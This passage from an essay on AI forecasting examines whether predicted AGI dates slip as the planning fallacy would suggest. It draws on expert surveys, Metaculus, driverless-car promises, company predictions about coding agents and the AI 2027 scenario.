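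Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, the slower of the two rates in the previous section. The experts' longer-term forecast implies a much greater slowdown. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that means a doubling time of roughly three years, though no single expert necessarily believed this, because the two medians come from separate questions. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from the May result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

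Cotra was also surprised, although she had finished third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. In January she made forecasts for 2026. With ten months of the year left, she called her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative" in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she revisited a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought AI had already proved it wrong, but found the case ambiguous on closer examination.

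AI has also begun to match the forecasters themselves. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one to two. A few months later, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

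In July 2026, the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on that test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). LEAP's question remains open because it requires AI to outperform the forecasters. The post, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, also compares AI's recent tournament results to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that AI still seems worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Even so, Silver's estimate now looks much too long.

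These early results for 2026 are biased toward forecasts that predicted too little progress. A score can pass its forecast in May, but nobody can say that it has fallen short until the year ends. The 2025 survey doesn't have this problem because Epoch AI reviewed it after the year was over, and its results were more balanced.

### What benchmark scores say about AGI

Forecasting contests need questions with clear answers, so their benchmarks, like METR's tasks, are mostly well-defined problems that a program can score. Companies can train models most easily on such problems, so the abilities these benchmarks measure are likely to improve first. Forecasters who underestimated progress on those abilities may not be underestimating progress on others.

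The gap between benchmark tasks and real work weakens the argument for earlier AGI dates more than leaked answers or training for the test do, because it would apply even if every score were genuine. In 2025, AI scored 1.13 on five of RE-Bench's seven machine-learning problems, above the human experts' level of 1. But in October 2026, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench gives quick feedback and rarely requires several things to happen at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

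Naam finds the same gap in data from Google, but he doesn't have comparable figures from Anthropic, one of the leading companies.

Revenue is a rough measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on a benchmark, since customers decide whether the product is worth paying for. Here the forecasts were too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if revenue had tripled in a year from the correct figure, the faster growth rate that many forecasters used, it would have reached only $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

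The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They hadn't expected AI to give people with little training significant help with such weapons. So forecasters underestimated some effects outside benchmarks too, though two questions are much weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

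An early benchmark result may shorten an AGI forecast only modestly. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster expects AI to master a benchmark in four years and to reach AGI ten years after that, for a total of 14. If AI masters the benchmark in one year, the forecast falls to 11 years. The benchmark estimate was four times too long, but the total shrinks by only about a fifth. To cut it further, the forecaster needs a reason to think the remaining work will also go faster than expected.

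As in the 2023 debate, much of the disagreement about AGI dates is about that remaining work. Epoch AI attributes the gap between Erdil's timeline and that of Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median was around 2031 at the time, largely to their different views of how well benchmarks measure progress toward AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the year's results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

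## How predicted AGI dates have moved

Most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, but people have been making them for decades, so we can check which way the dates move. Forecasters who kept underestimating the remaining work would have to keep moving their dates later, as the builders of a late railway do. The slip rate measures this:

slip rate = (new date − old date) / (years between the two forecasts).

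- Someone who predicts 2040 in the year 2020 and 2042 in the year 2024 has a slip rate of 2/4 = 0.5.
- If the second prediction is 2044, the slip rate is 4/4 = 1, and AGI is still 20 years away.

A negative rate means the predicted date moved earlier. Forecasters as optimistic as the thesis students (*k* = 1.6) would push their predicted AGI date back by about 0.4 years every year, according to the earlier formula, 1 − 1/*k* for a delay factor *k*.

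### Is AGI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Two researchers had searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, using the date given a 50% chance if there was one and the midpoint if the prediction was a range. If a source reported many experts' opinions, he used the median expert's.

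If everyone always said AI was 20 years away, the slip rate would be 1. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering among experts "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. The remaining predictions often varied by fifty years. The data did not support another popular theory, that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's expected death.

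Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had placed AI about as far in the future as the other predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala therefore suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. However, only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2030 can't be among the failures, however typical that view was.

The collection also overrepresents people who were keen to publish a date. A survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and it suggests that most computer scientists didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong's procedure counts a survey as one prediction, the same as one journalist's guess. The early optimists may not have been typical of their field.

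A slip rate should track one forecaster or one question over time, so comparing different people's predictions is also a poor way to measure it. Armstrong and Sotala quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil as saying he has consistently predicted 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test by conversing like a human, which is a slip rate of 0.

They advised people to be much more uncertain about any AI date, rather than to move it later. They thought people could predict when hard work would finish, especially when others were doing it, but not when someone would have a new idea. If AGI needs new ideas, a forecast can be wrong by decades in either direction.

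### The AI Impacts surveys

The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016, which makes its surveys a better test. The dates below are for high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task).

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away | Slip rate since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
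| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | −0.2 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | −11 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | −4 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' page on the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). The median dates come from a Hungarian news report on the results, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), except for the 2022 date. That date, 2060, comes from Grace and colleagues, while Portfolio gives it as 2059.

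Over eight years, the median predicted date moved 19 years earlier, an average slip rate of about −2.3. The planning fallacy predicts a positive rate, with dates moving later. But 13 of those 19 years came in a single step between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers seem to have reacted to news from that period more than they steadily corrected an old mistake.

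Changes in who answered may explain part of the movement. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two surveys went to authors from two machine-learning conferences. The 2024 survey went to authors from six conferences and journals, and only about 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

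Asking the same people again avoids this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, a slip rate of nearly 5, although the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. So before ChatGPT, the evidence was mixed on whether predicted dates were moving earlier or later.

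The date for full automation of labor has swung even more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 100 years, or about 2116. The combined forecast was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The first figure is a median of individual answers while the others come from combined curves, so it is uncertain whether the apparent move to a later date between 2016 and 2022 was real. This difference in method doesn't affect the 48-year drop over the next fourteen months. When probability is spread thinly over a century or more, a small change in opinion can move the median by decades.

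### Milestones that came early and late

The 2016 respondents also made forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, and Levermore (2023) judged which of them AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The survey had asked when a well-funded laboratory could build each system within a year, so Levermore compared these results with the forecasts for early 2022, 5.5 years after the survey. He counted ten achieved tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine.

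| Median forecast and outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Due by early 2022, achieved | Winning at poker, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions, grouping unfamiliar objects |
| Due by early 2022, not achieved | Winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, winning Atari games after 20 minutes' training, folding laundry |
| Due later, already achieved | Writing good Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no known answer, transcribing speech, making video from a photograph, explaining its own play in a game |

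The other 18 tasks were forecast for later dates, and AI had not yet achieved them. AI was ahead of the forecasts mainly in language and coding and behind them in games and robotics, so applying the same correction to every task would have missed the main pattern.

Levermore tested such corrections with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, close to the thesis students' delay factor, raised the score to 0.27. Dividing every wait by 1.5 raised it to 0.29.

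A typical planning-fallacy correction would have made the forecasts on these tasks less accurate than answering 50% every time. The test is somewhat unfair to that correction, because Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which made the forecasts look more cautious than they were before he added any delay. He also warned that accuracy on such tasks may not carry over to AGI. The median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed by 2026, so repeating his exercise would be a much better test.

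### A date that moved later

Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general AI" have slipped recently. In August 2025, the forecasters' median date was April 2027, 20 months away. By July 2026, it was August 2028, 25 months away. The date had slipped by 16 months over 11 months, a slip rate of about 1.5.

Over the same period, the predicted date for Metaculus's stricter question, which also requires robotic skills, moved by only about three months, to October 2032. If forecasters had decided that AI overall was slowing down, that date should have moved more. The weaker question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a Turing test and an old video game, so doubts about those tests can push back its predicted date even if AI progresses as expected.

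The slip followed a much larger move toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus's AGI forecasts had gone from 50 years away to about five by 2025, even for the version of the question that includes robotics. They find that expert surveys and models based on computing power moved in the same direction, and argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence. But it adds less than three independent measurements would, because all these forecasters saw the same products come out and many read each other's forecasts. Individual forecasters also sometimes move their dates later, as Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has done.

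LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters from the previous section, gave later dates in spring 2026. Its median expert predicted AGI by 2050 and its median superforecaster by 2047, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. The experts' forecast therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and a median without that assumption would be later.

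LEAP's 2050 and the 2042 that researchers gave AI Impacts about 17 months earlier come from different people answering different questions, so the gap does not show that predictions slipped by nearly 6 years per year. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a median date of about 2040 to 2050 from a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' first survey, about four years later, gave 2061, but much of that difference of 11 to 21 years may come from differing definitions rather than a slip.

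Definitions can also make AGI seem to have arrived already. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, the kind of event whose timing Armstrong and Sotala considered hardest to predict.

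### Why good forecasts shouldn't move predictably

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, but is sure that a year from now she will say 30%. Whatever makes her sure is already a reason to say 30% today. More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is:

*P*(AGI by 2040) = Σ *P*(news *i*) × *P*(AGI by 2040, given news *i*).

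Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain year. If good news would raise her forecast to 50%, bad news would lower it to 30%, and both are equally likely, her forecast is consistent because the two average to 40%. She should expect to change her mind, but not in a direction she can predict. Anyone who expects AGI dates to slip should therefore include the expected slip in the date they predict today.

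This rule applies to probabilities and to the average date, but not exactly to the median. The rule also covers cases where AGI arrives in the meantime, but we can only observe a predicted date slipping while AGI hasn't arrived.

Imagine a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. She expects it in 20 years on average. After one year, there is a 19 in 20 chance that it hasn't come, which moves her average date a year later. There is a 1 in 20 chance that it has come, 19 years before that date. The expected change is

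(19/20 × 1) − (1/20 × 19) = 0.

Her forecast is consistent, but her predicted date would stay 20 years away until the year AGI arrived. A slip rate of 1 is therefore compatible with perfect forecasting, and the joke that AI is always 20 years away is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it sounds.

For other forecasts, let *f* be the chance of arrival per year. If time passes with no news except that AGI hasn't arrived, the median date moves at a rate of

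*f*(now) / (2 × *f*(median date)).

This equals 1 in the example above. It is 0.5 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over a fixed period starting now, and close to 0 for one that puts almost no probability on the near future. If Metaculus's forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance, waiting alone would explain 11 of the 16 months by which their date for weakly general AI moved. Waiting should also have pushed the AI Impacts dates later, so the news that pulled them earlier must have moved them by more than the table shows.

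People who use past revisions to correct today's forecasts must also accept corrections toward earlier dates. Converting the average slip rate of −2.3 in the AI Impacts surveys into a delay factor gives 1/(1 + 2.3), or about 0.3. Multiplying the 18 years that remained in the December 2024 survey by this factor puts high-level machine intelligence around 2030. The argument for that date is weak because most of the movement came from one jump. All three revisions were toward earlier dates, but that would happen one time in eight even if earlier and later revisions were equally likely.

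A past slip in a predicted AGI date is a reason to add time only if it is larger than the passage of time without AGI would explain and the forecaster hasn't already allowed for it. Metaculus forecasters can see the history of the group's date when they enter their own, so some have probably allowed for past slips. Kokotajlo certainly had in 2023, when he doubled his estimate. Survey respondents don't see such a record, so correcting their dates is easier to justify, but in the AI Impacts series the correction would move the dates earlier.

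## Company predictions for driverless cars and AI agents

If the planning fallacy affects AI forecasts, it should show most clearly in the dates company leaders give for their own products. Driverless cars have the longest record, because company leaders first promised them more than ten years ago.

### Four promises about driverless cars

In March 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless-car project, said that his older son would be old enough for a driving license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. Over the next four years, Ford, General Motors and Tesla each gave a date for robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with nobody driving.

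| Promise | Made | Due | What the company delivered | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no license needed | March 2015 | Autumn 2019 | Driverless rides for the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and in San Francisco in June 2024 | 1.2 or 2.1 |
| Ford: robotaxis without steering wheels | August 2016 | 2021 | None; its partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 | – |
| General Motors: a large service in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | A small paid service in San Francisco in June 2022 | At least 2.2 |
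| Tesla: over a million robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | A small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car | At least 3.7 |

The last two factors are minimums because General Motors and Tesla delivered much less than they had promised. Ford has no delay factor because it gave up, like many of the teams in Kahneman's curriculum story, so an average that leaves Ford out understates the industry's delays. These promises are also famous partly because the companies missed them, so they don't show how late a typical promise was.

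Google's project, which became Waymo, came closest. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in parts of five US metropolitan areas. But Obsolete's book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* notes that autonomous vehicles still need some human intervention.

Predictions about the social effects of driverless cars did worse. In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. His prediction appears in Keenable's timeline *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

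Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has had a high slip rate. In December 2015 he said that complete autonomy was about two years away, and for most of the next decade he kept promising it within a year or so. A good forecaster can have a slip rate near 1 if the chance of success is the same every year, but that doesn't explain Musk's record. If the average wait had been two years, the chance of still waiting after the nine and a half years to the Austin launch would have been *e*<sup>−9.5/2</sup>, or under 1%.

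### Why the cars came late

Driving is mostly routine, so a prototype that handles the routine looks nearly finished. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without help 98% of the time, but a fleet of 100 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will need help ten times a day. Each situation that causes trouble is rare, but there are many kinds, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a mattress on the highway, or a flooded street. Kahneman and Tversky's argument about mishaps applies here too, because someone who pictures a normal trip leaves out nearly all of these situations.

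A company also has to show that its cars are safe. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. If driverless cars caused deaths at rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles would be *e*<sup>−*rN*</sup>. To push that chance below 5%, the cars must drive about

*N* = 3/*r* miles,

or 300 million miles without a death, just to show that they are probably no worse than people. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 14 years. Minor crashes are more common and give an answer sooner, but a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

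Robotaxi companies need regulators' permission to operate. In California, one agency must approve driving without a person at the wheel, and another must approve charging passengers. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and a little over a year later General Motors stopped funding the service.

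Only some of these causes apply to AGI. Rare situations matter for any system that has to work alone, including the AI remote workers in the 2023 debate. The need to prove safety and get permission matters a great deal if the definition of AGI requires economic use, but much less for a forecast of what AI can do or for agents that a company uses in its own research.

### Hinton and the radiologists

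In 2016, deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks well-known predictions, marks Hinton's forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and researchers expect the supply to grow by about another quarter by 2055 without ending the shortage. In August 2026, the website's *The Wire* (2026) summarized an article that found AI had changed the job but not eliminated it. If the forecast is judged by whether AI has replaced radiologists, its delay factor is at least 2.

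However, Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is different from the website's test of whether demand for radiologists fell. An AI system could read many kinds of scan better than a doctor while hospitals still hired doctors to handle unusual cases, talk to colleagues and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In his advice, Hinton treated the ability to read scans as most of what it takes to replace a radiologist.

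Hinton was also not making a prediction about his own project. He was an expert in deep learning but not in radiology, so his mistake looks more like Hofstadter's about chess than like the planning fallacy. Both misjudged what a job required, although Hofstadter overestimated how hard it would be for a machine and Hinton underestimated it.

### Code, agents and superhuman AI

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

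Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and how well his prediction held up depends on that. Keenable reports that later public estimates at major companies were around 25–30%, but Anthropic's figure is much higher. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company's engineers accepted into its shared codebase in May. Even if Anthropic had reached 90% that month, 14 months after the prediction, the delay factor would be 2.3 measured against the end of Amodei's range.

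Going from 80% to 90% also more than doubles the number of lines AI writes for each line a person writes, from four to nine. The share can rise without people writing any less if AI produces code that nobody would otherwise have written. A year after the prediction, *Claim Chowder* (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, concluded that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines, and that Amodei's mistake was oversimplifying.

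Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) is less charitable to Amodei. It argues that he made the same six-month forecast in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026, which would be a slip rate of 1. But the headline it objects to is about automating software engineering, while the March forecast was about writing code. Engineers also decide what to build, check that it works and repair it when it fails, so someone who predicts that AI will write the code, and later that it will do the whole job, hasn't necessarily moved a deadline.

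Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, worded his forecast more carefully. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The first half is easy to meet, since programmers were using agents by the end of the year. The second half is a much stronger claim. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave the forecast four points out of ten, citing the research firm Gartner's finding that 74% of companies still struggled to take AI beyond a trial. AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as missed, and reported in August 2026 that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had dropped a plan to reorganize around AI agents that included cutting some teams by 60%.

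Musk's forecast is less open to dispute. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year." According to Intelligibberish, he later gave a 10% chance that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would be AGI, a large retreat from his earlier forecast.

These scorecards don't show how often company leaders are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately picks the highest-profile predictions, and bold claims with near deadlines attract attention but are also more likely to fail. Only five of the eleven predictions it tracks had been resolved by September 2026, and four of those were wrong. The one correct prediction, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, came from a bet between two AI researchers, not from a company.

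### OpenAI's research goals

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published something closer to a project schedule, with the goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The delay factor is therefore about 1, which is better than for any of the driverless-car promises.

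How much this counts against the planning fallacy depends on the definition. "Can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate, and "under human direction" allows a lot of help. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, states that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents working alone still failed at most tasks of that length in October, so a stricter definition, such as finishing most day-long tasks without help, would have meant a missed deadline.

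Companies that set a date in advance often meet it by adjusting what they deliver, and an observer who looks only at the date won't see the change. OpenAI announced its success and the details of what counted as success in the same post, so outsiders can't fully tell whether it planned well or adjusted the target. To OpenAI's credit, the same research program published the success rates that give outsiders reason to doubt.

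The 2028 goal will be a better test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents did more at every stage of research between January and August, but still rarely did high-level planning. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. An automated researcher would have to take over at least some of that work, and a program can't easily check whether such work is right. Applying the thesis students' delay factor of 1.6 to the 18 months that remained in September 2026 moves the date from March 2028 to early 2029.

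### Capability and dependable use

Despite those failure rates, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also surveyed researchers on what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

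An unreliable agent can be worth this much because a failure costs little when someone checks the work. If a task would take a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and briefing and checking it take *c* hours, then handing over the task saves on average

*pT* − *c* hours.

An agent that succeeds 35% of the time on a six-hour task saves an average of 1.1 hours per attempt after an hour of checking, even if every failed attempt is useless. A robotaxi passenger can't throw away a bad trip and start again. This is why coding agents came into daily use with success rates far too low for a car, and why promises that agents will help people can come true early while promises that they will replace people can come true late.

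Naam tries to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. He estimates that the research tasks AI completes 80% of the time in real work are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear or impossible assignments. Extrapolating from general capability scores to METR's benchmark would give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

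A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling every four months. Anyone using a benchmark to predict when AI agents will be dependable could add those months as a rough correction. But Naam also mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3, or about seven months. Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than the benchmark. If so, the lag will grow over time, and adding a fixed number of months won't correct for it.

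In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics. He also predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which Keenable lists among the forecasts whose deadlines have passed. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political writer Richard Hanania argues more generally that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the economic growth and job losses others predicted haven't appeared.

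### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic. He suggests that what leaders predict will happen in six months should be expected in six to 18.

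The method is to compare numerical forecasts with the latest results. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, an expert panel that Todd joined in August 2025, and others come from surveys and his own articles.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% in September |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
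| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion in July |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed in September |
| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Open, perhaps too high |

The mathematics result is the most extreme. OpenAI says that its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Checking the proof could take several years, but if it holds, AI did in under two years what the median researcher expected to take about thirty, a delay factor of about 0.06. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

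Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted progress that was too slow. He attributes the errors partly to hedging. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Correcting for the planning fallacy would have pushed him further toward the slower trend and made his forecasts worse.

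Several things weaken the scorecard as evidence. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and several concern mathematics, where AI has improved unusually fast. The period is short, and, as in the forecasting contests, questions about 2026 that are still open can't yet show that a forecast predicted progress too fast. Todd also has a stake in the answer. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organization that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI helps to vindicate him. But he reports his own misses in detail, and in most of the contests that other organizations scored, outside forecasters also underestimated AI.

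### Whose dates should move later?

The pattern resembles the classic experiment with students and observers, but this resemblance may not justify moving only company leaders' predicted dates later.

The two groups are hard to compare because they mostly answered different questions. Panels of outsiders forecast test scores, while the best-known promises from company leaders concerned jobs, finished products and AGI itself. If asked, leaders might have been too cautious about FrontierMath, and outsiders might have been too optimistic about robotaxis. Todd's table gives a little evidence beyond test scores, because it shows that outsiders also underestimated workplace use and revenue. But most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So the difference between insiders and outsiders seems real, but part of it is a difference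 between what AI can do and what people can rely on it to do.

Company leaders may also give early dates to attract investors, customers or staff, much like Flyvbjerg's planners competing for funds. Correcting their predictions based on their past record also adjusts for bias from this motive.

Todd calls the leaders' error small, and in months it was. But what they predicted would take six months took six to 18, or 1 to 3 times as long, and the middle of that range, 2, is worse than the students' 1.6. Six-month predictions can't show whether leaders tend to be up to a year late or to take up to three times as long as they predict, and these would imply very different dates for AGI.

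In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official AGI timeline from an AI company. The table uses January 2027 as the predicted date and lists the forecast beside OpenAI's goal for an automated researcher. It counts the time for each from when the company announced it.

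| Forecast | Stated date | A year late | Three times the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI | January 2027 | January 2028 | September 2030 |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2029 | January 2033 |

The driverless car predictions support multiplying a company's predicted time rather than adding a year to it. General Motors was more than two years late on a promise of about two years, and Tesla was more than four years late on a promise of less than two, so adding one year would not have been enough for either. But those products had to work in public with nobody ready to take over. OpenAI's AI intern, which arrived on time, is a closer precedent for an AI researcher that works inside a company under human supervision, and it suggests a much smaller correction.

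## The AI 2027 scenario compared with events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors. It describes the coming years almost month by month, with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power, so we can measure how far events have fallen behind it. Company leaders often make much vaguer promises, which leave room to argue about whether the results came late.

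In the scenario, a fictional American AI company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research. By August the company has an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers, and by December it has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that this timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the scenario's timetable, although 2027 was still among the most likely single years for the superhuman coder. Events could therefore lag somewhat behind the scenario without showing that its authors' own forecasts were too early.

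In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario similar to AI 2027 that ran to 2026. His co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. Two of the exceptions happened earlier than he predicted. In late 2022, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which he had expected in 2025, and the US restricted chip exports to China, which he had expected in mid-2024. His record gave no clear reason to expect the new scenario to run late.

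### Extending the task-length trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the two models behind the 2027 date. Both forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

The simpler model extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes in March 2025 and estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They took the date when the horizon would be long enough, added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release.

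How long is long enough was a matter of judgment, and the two forecasters differed by a factor of 80. Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months. Lifland thought six months would do on real work, but set the bar at ten working years on METR's tasks to allow for the difference between the two. They also had to guess whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Leaving out the smaller adjustments, those choices give these waits:

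| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months (late 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months (spring 2031) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

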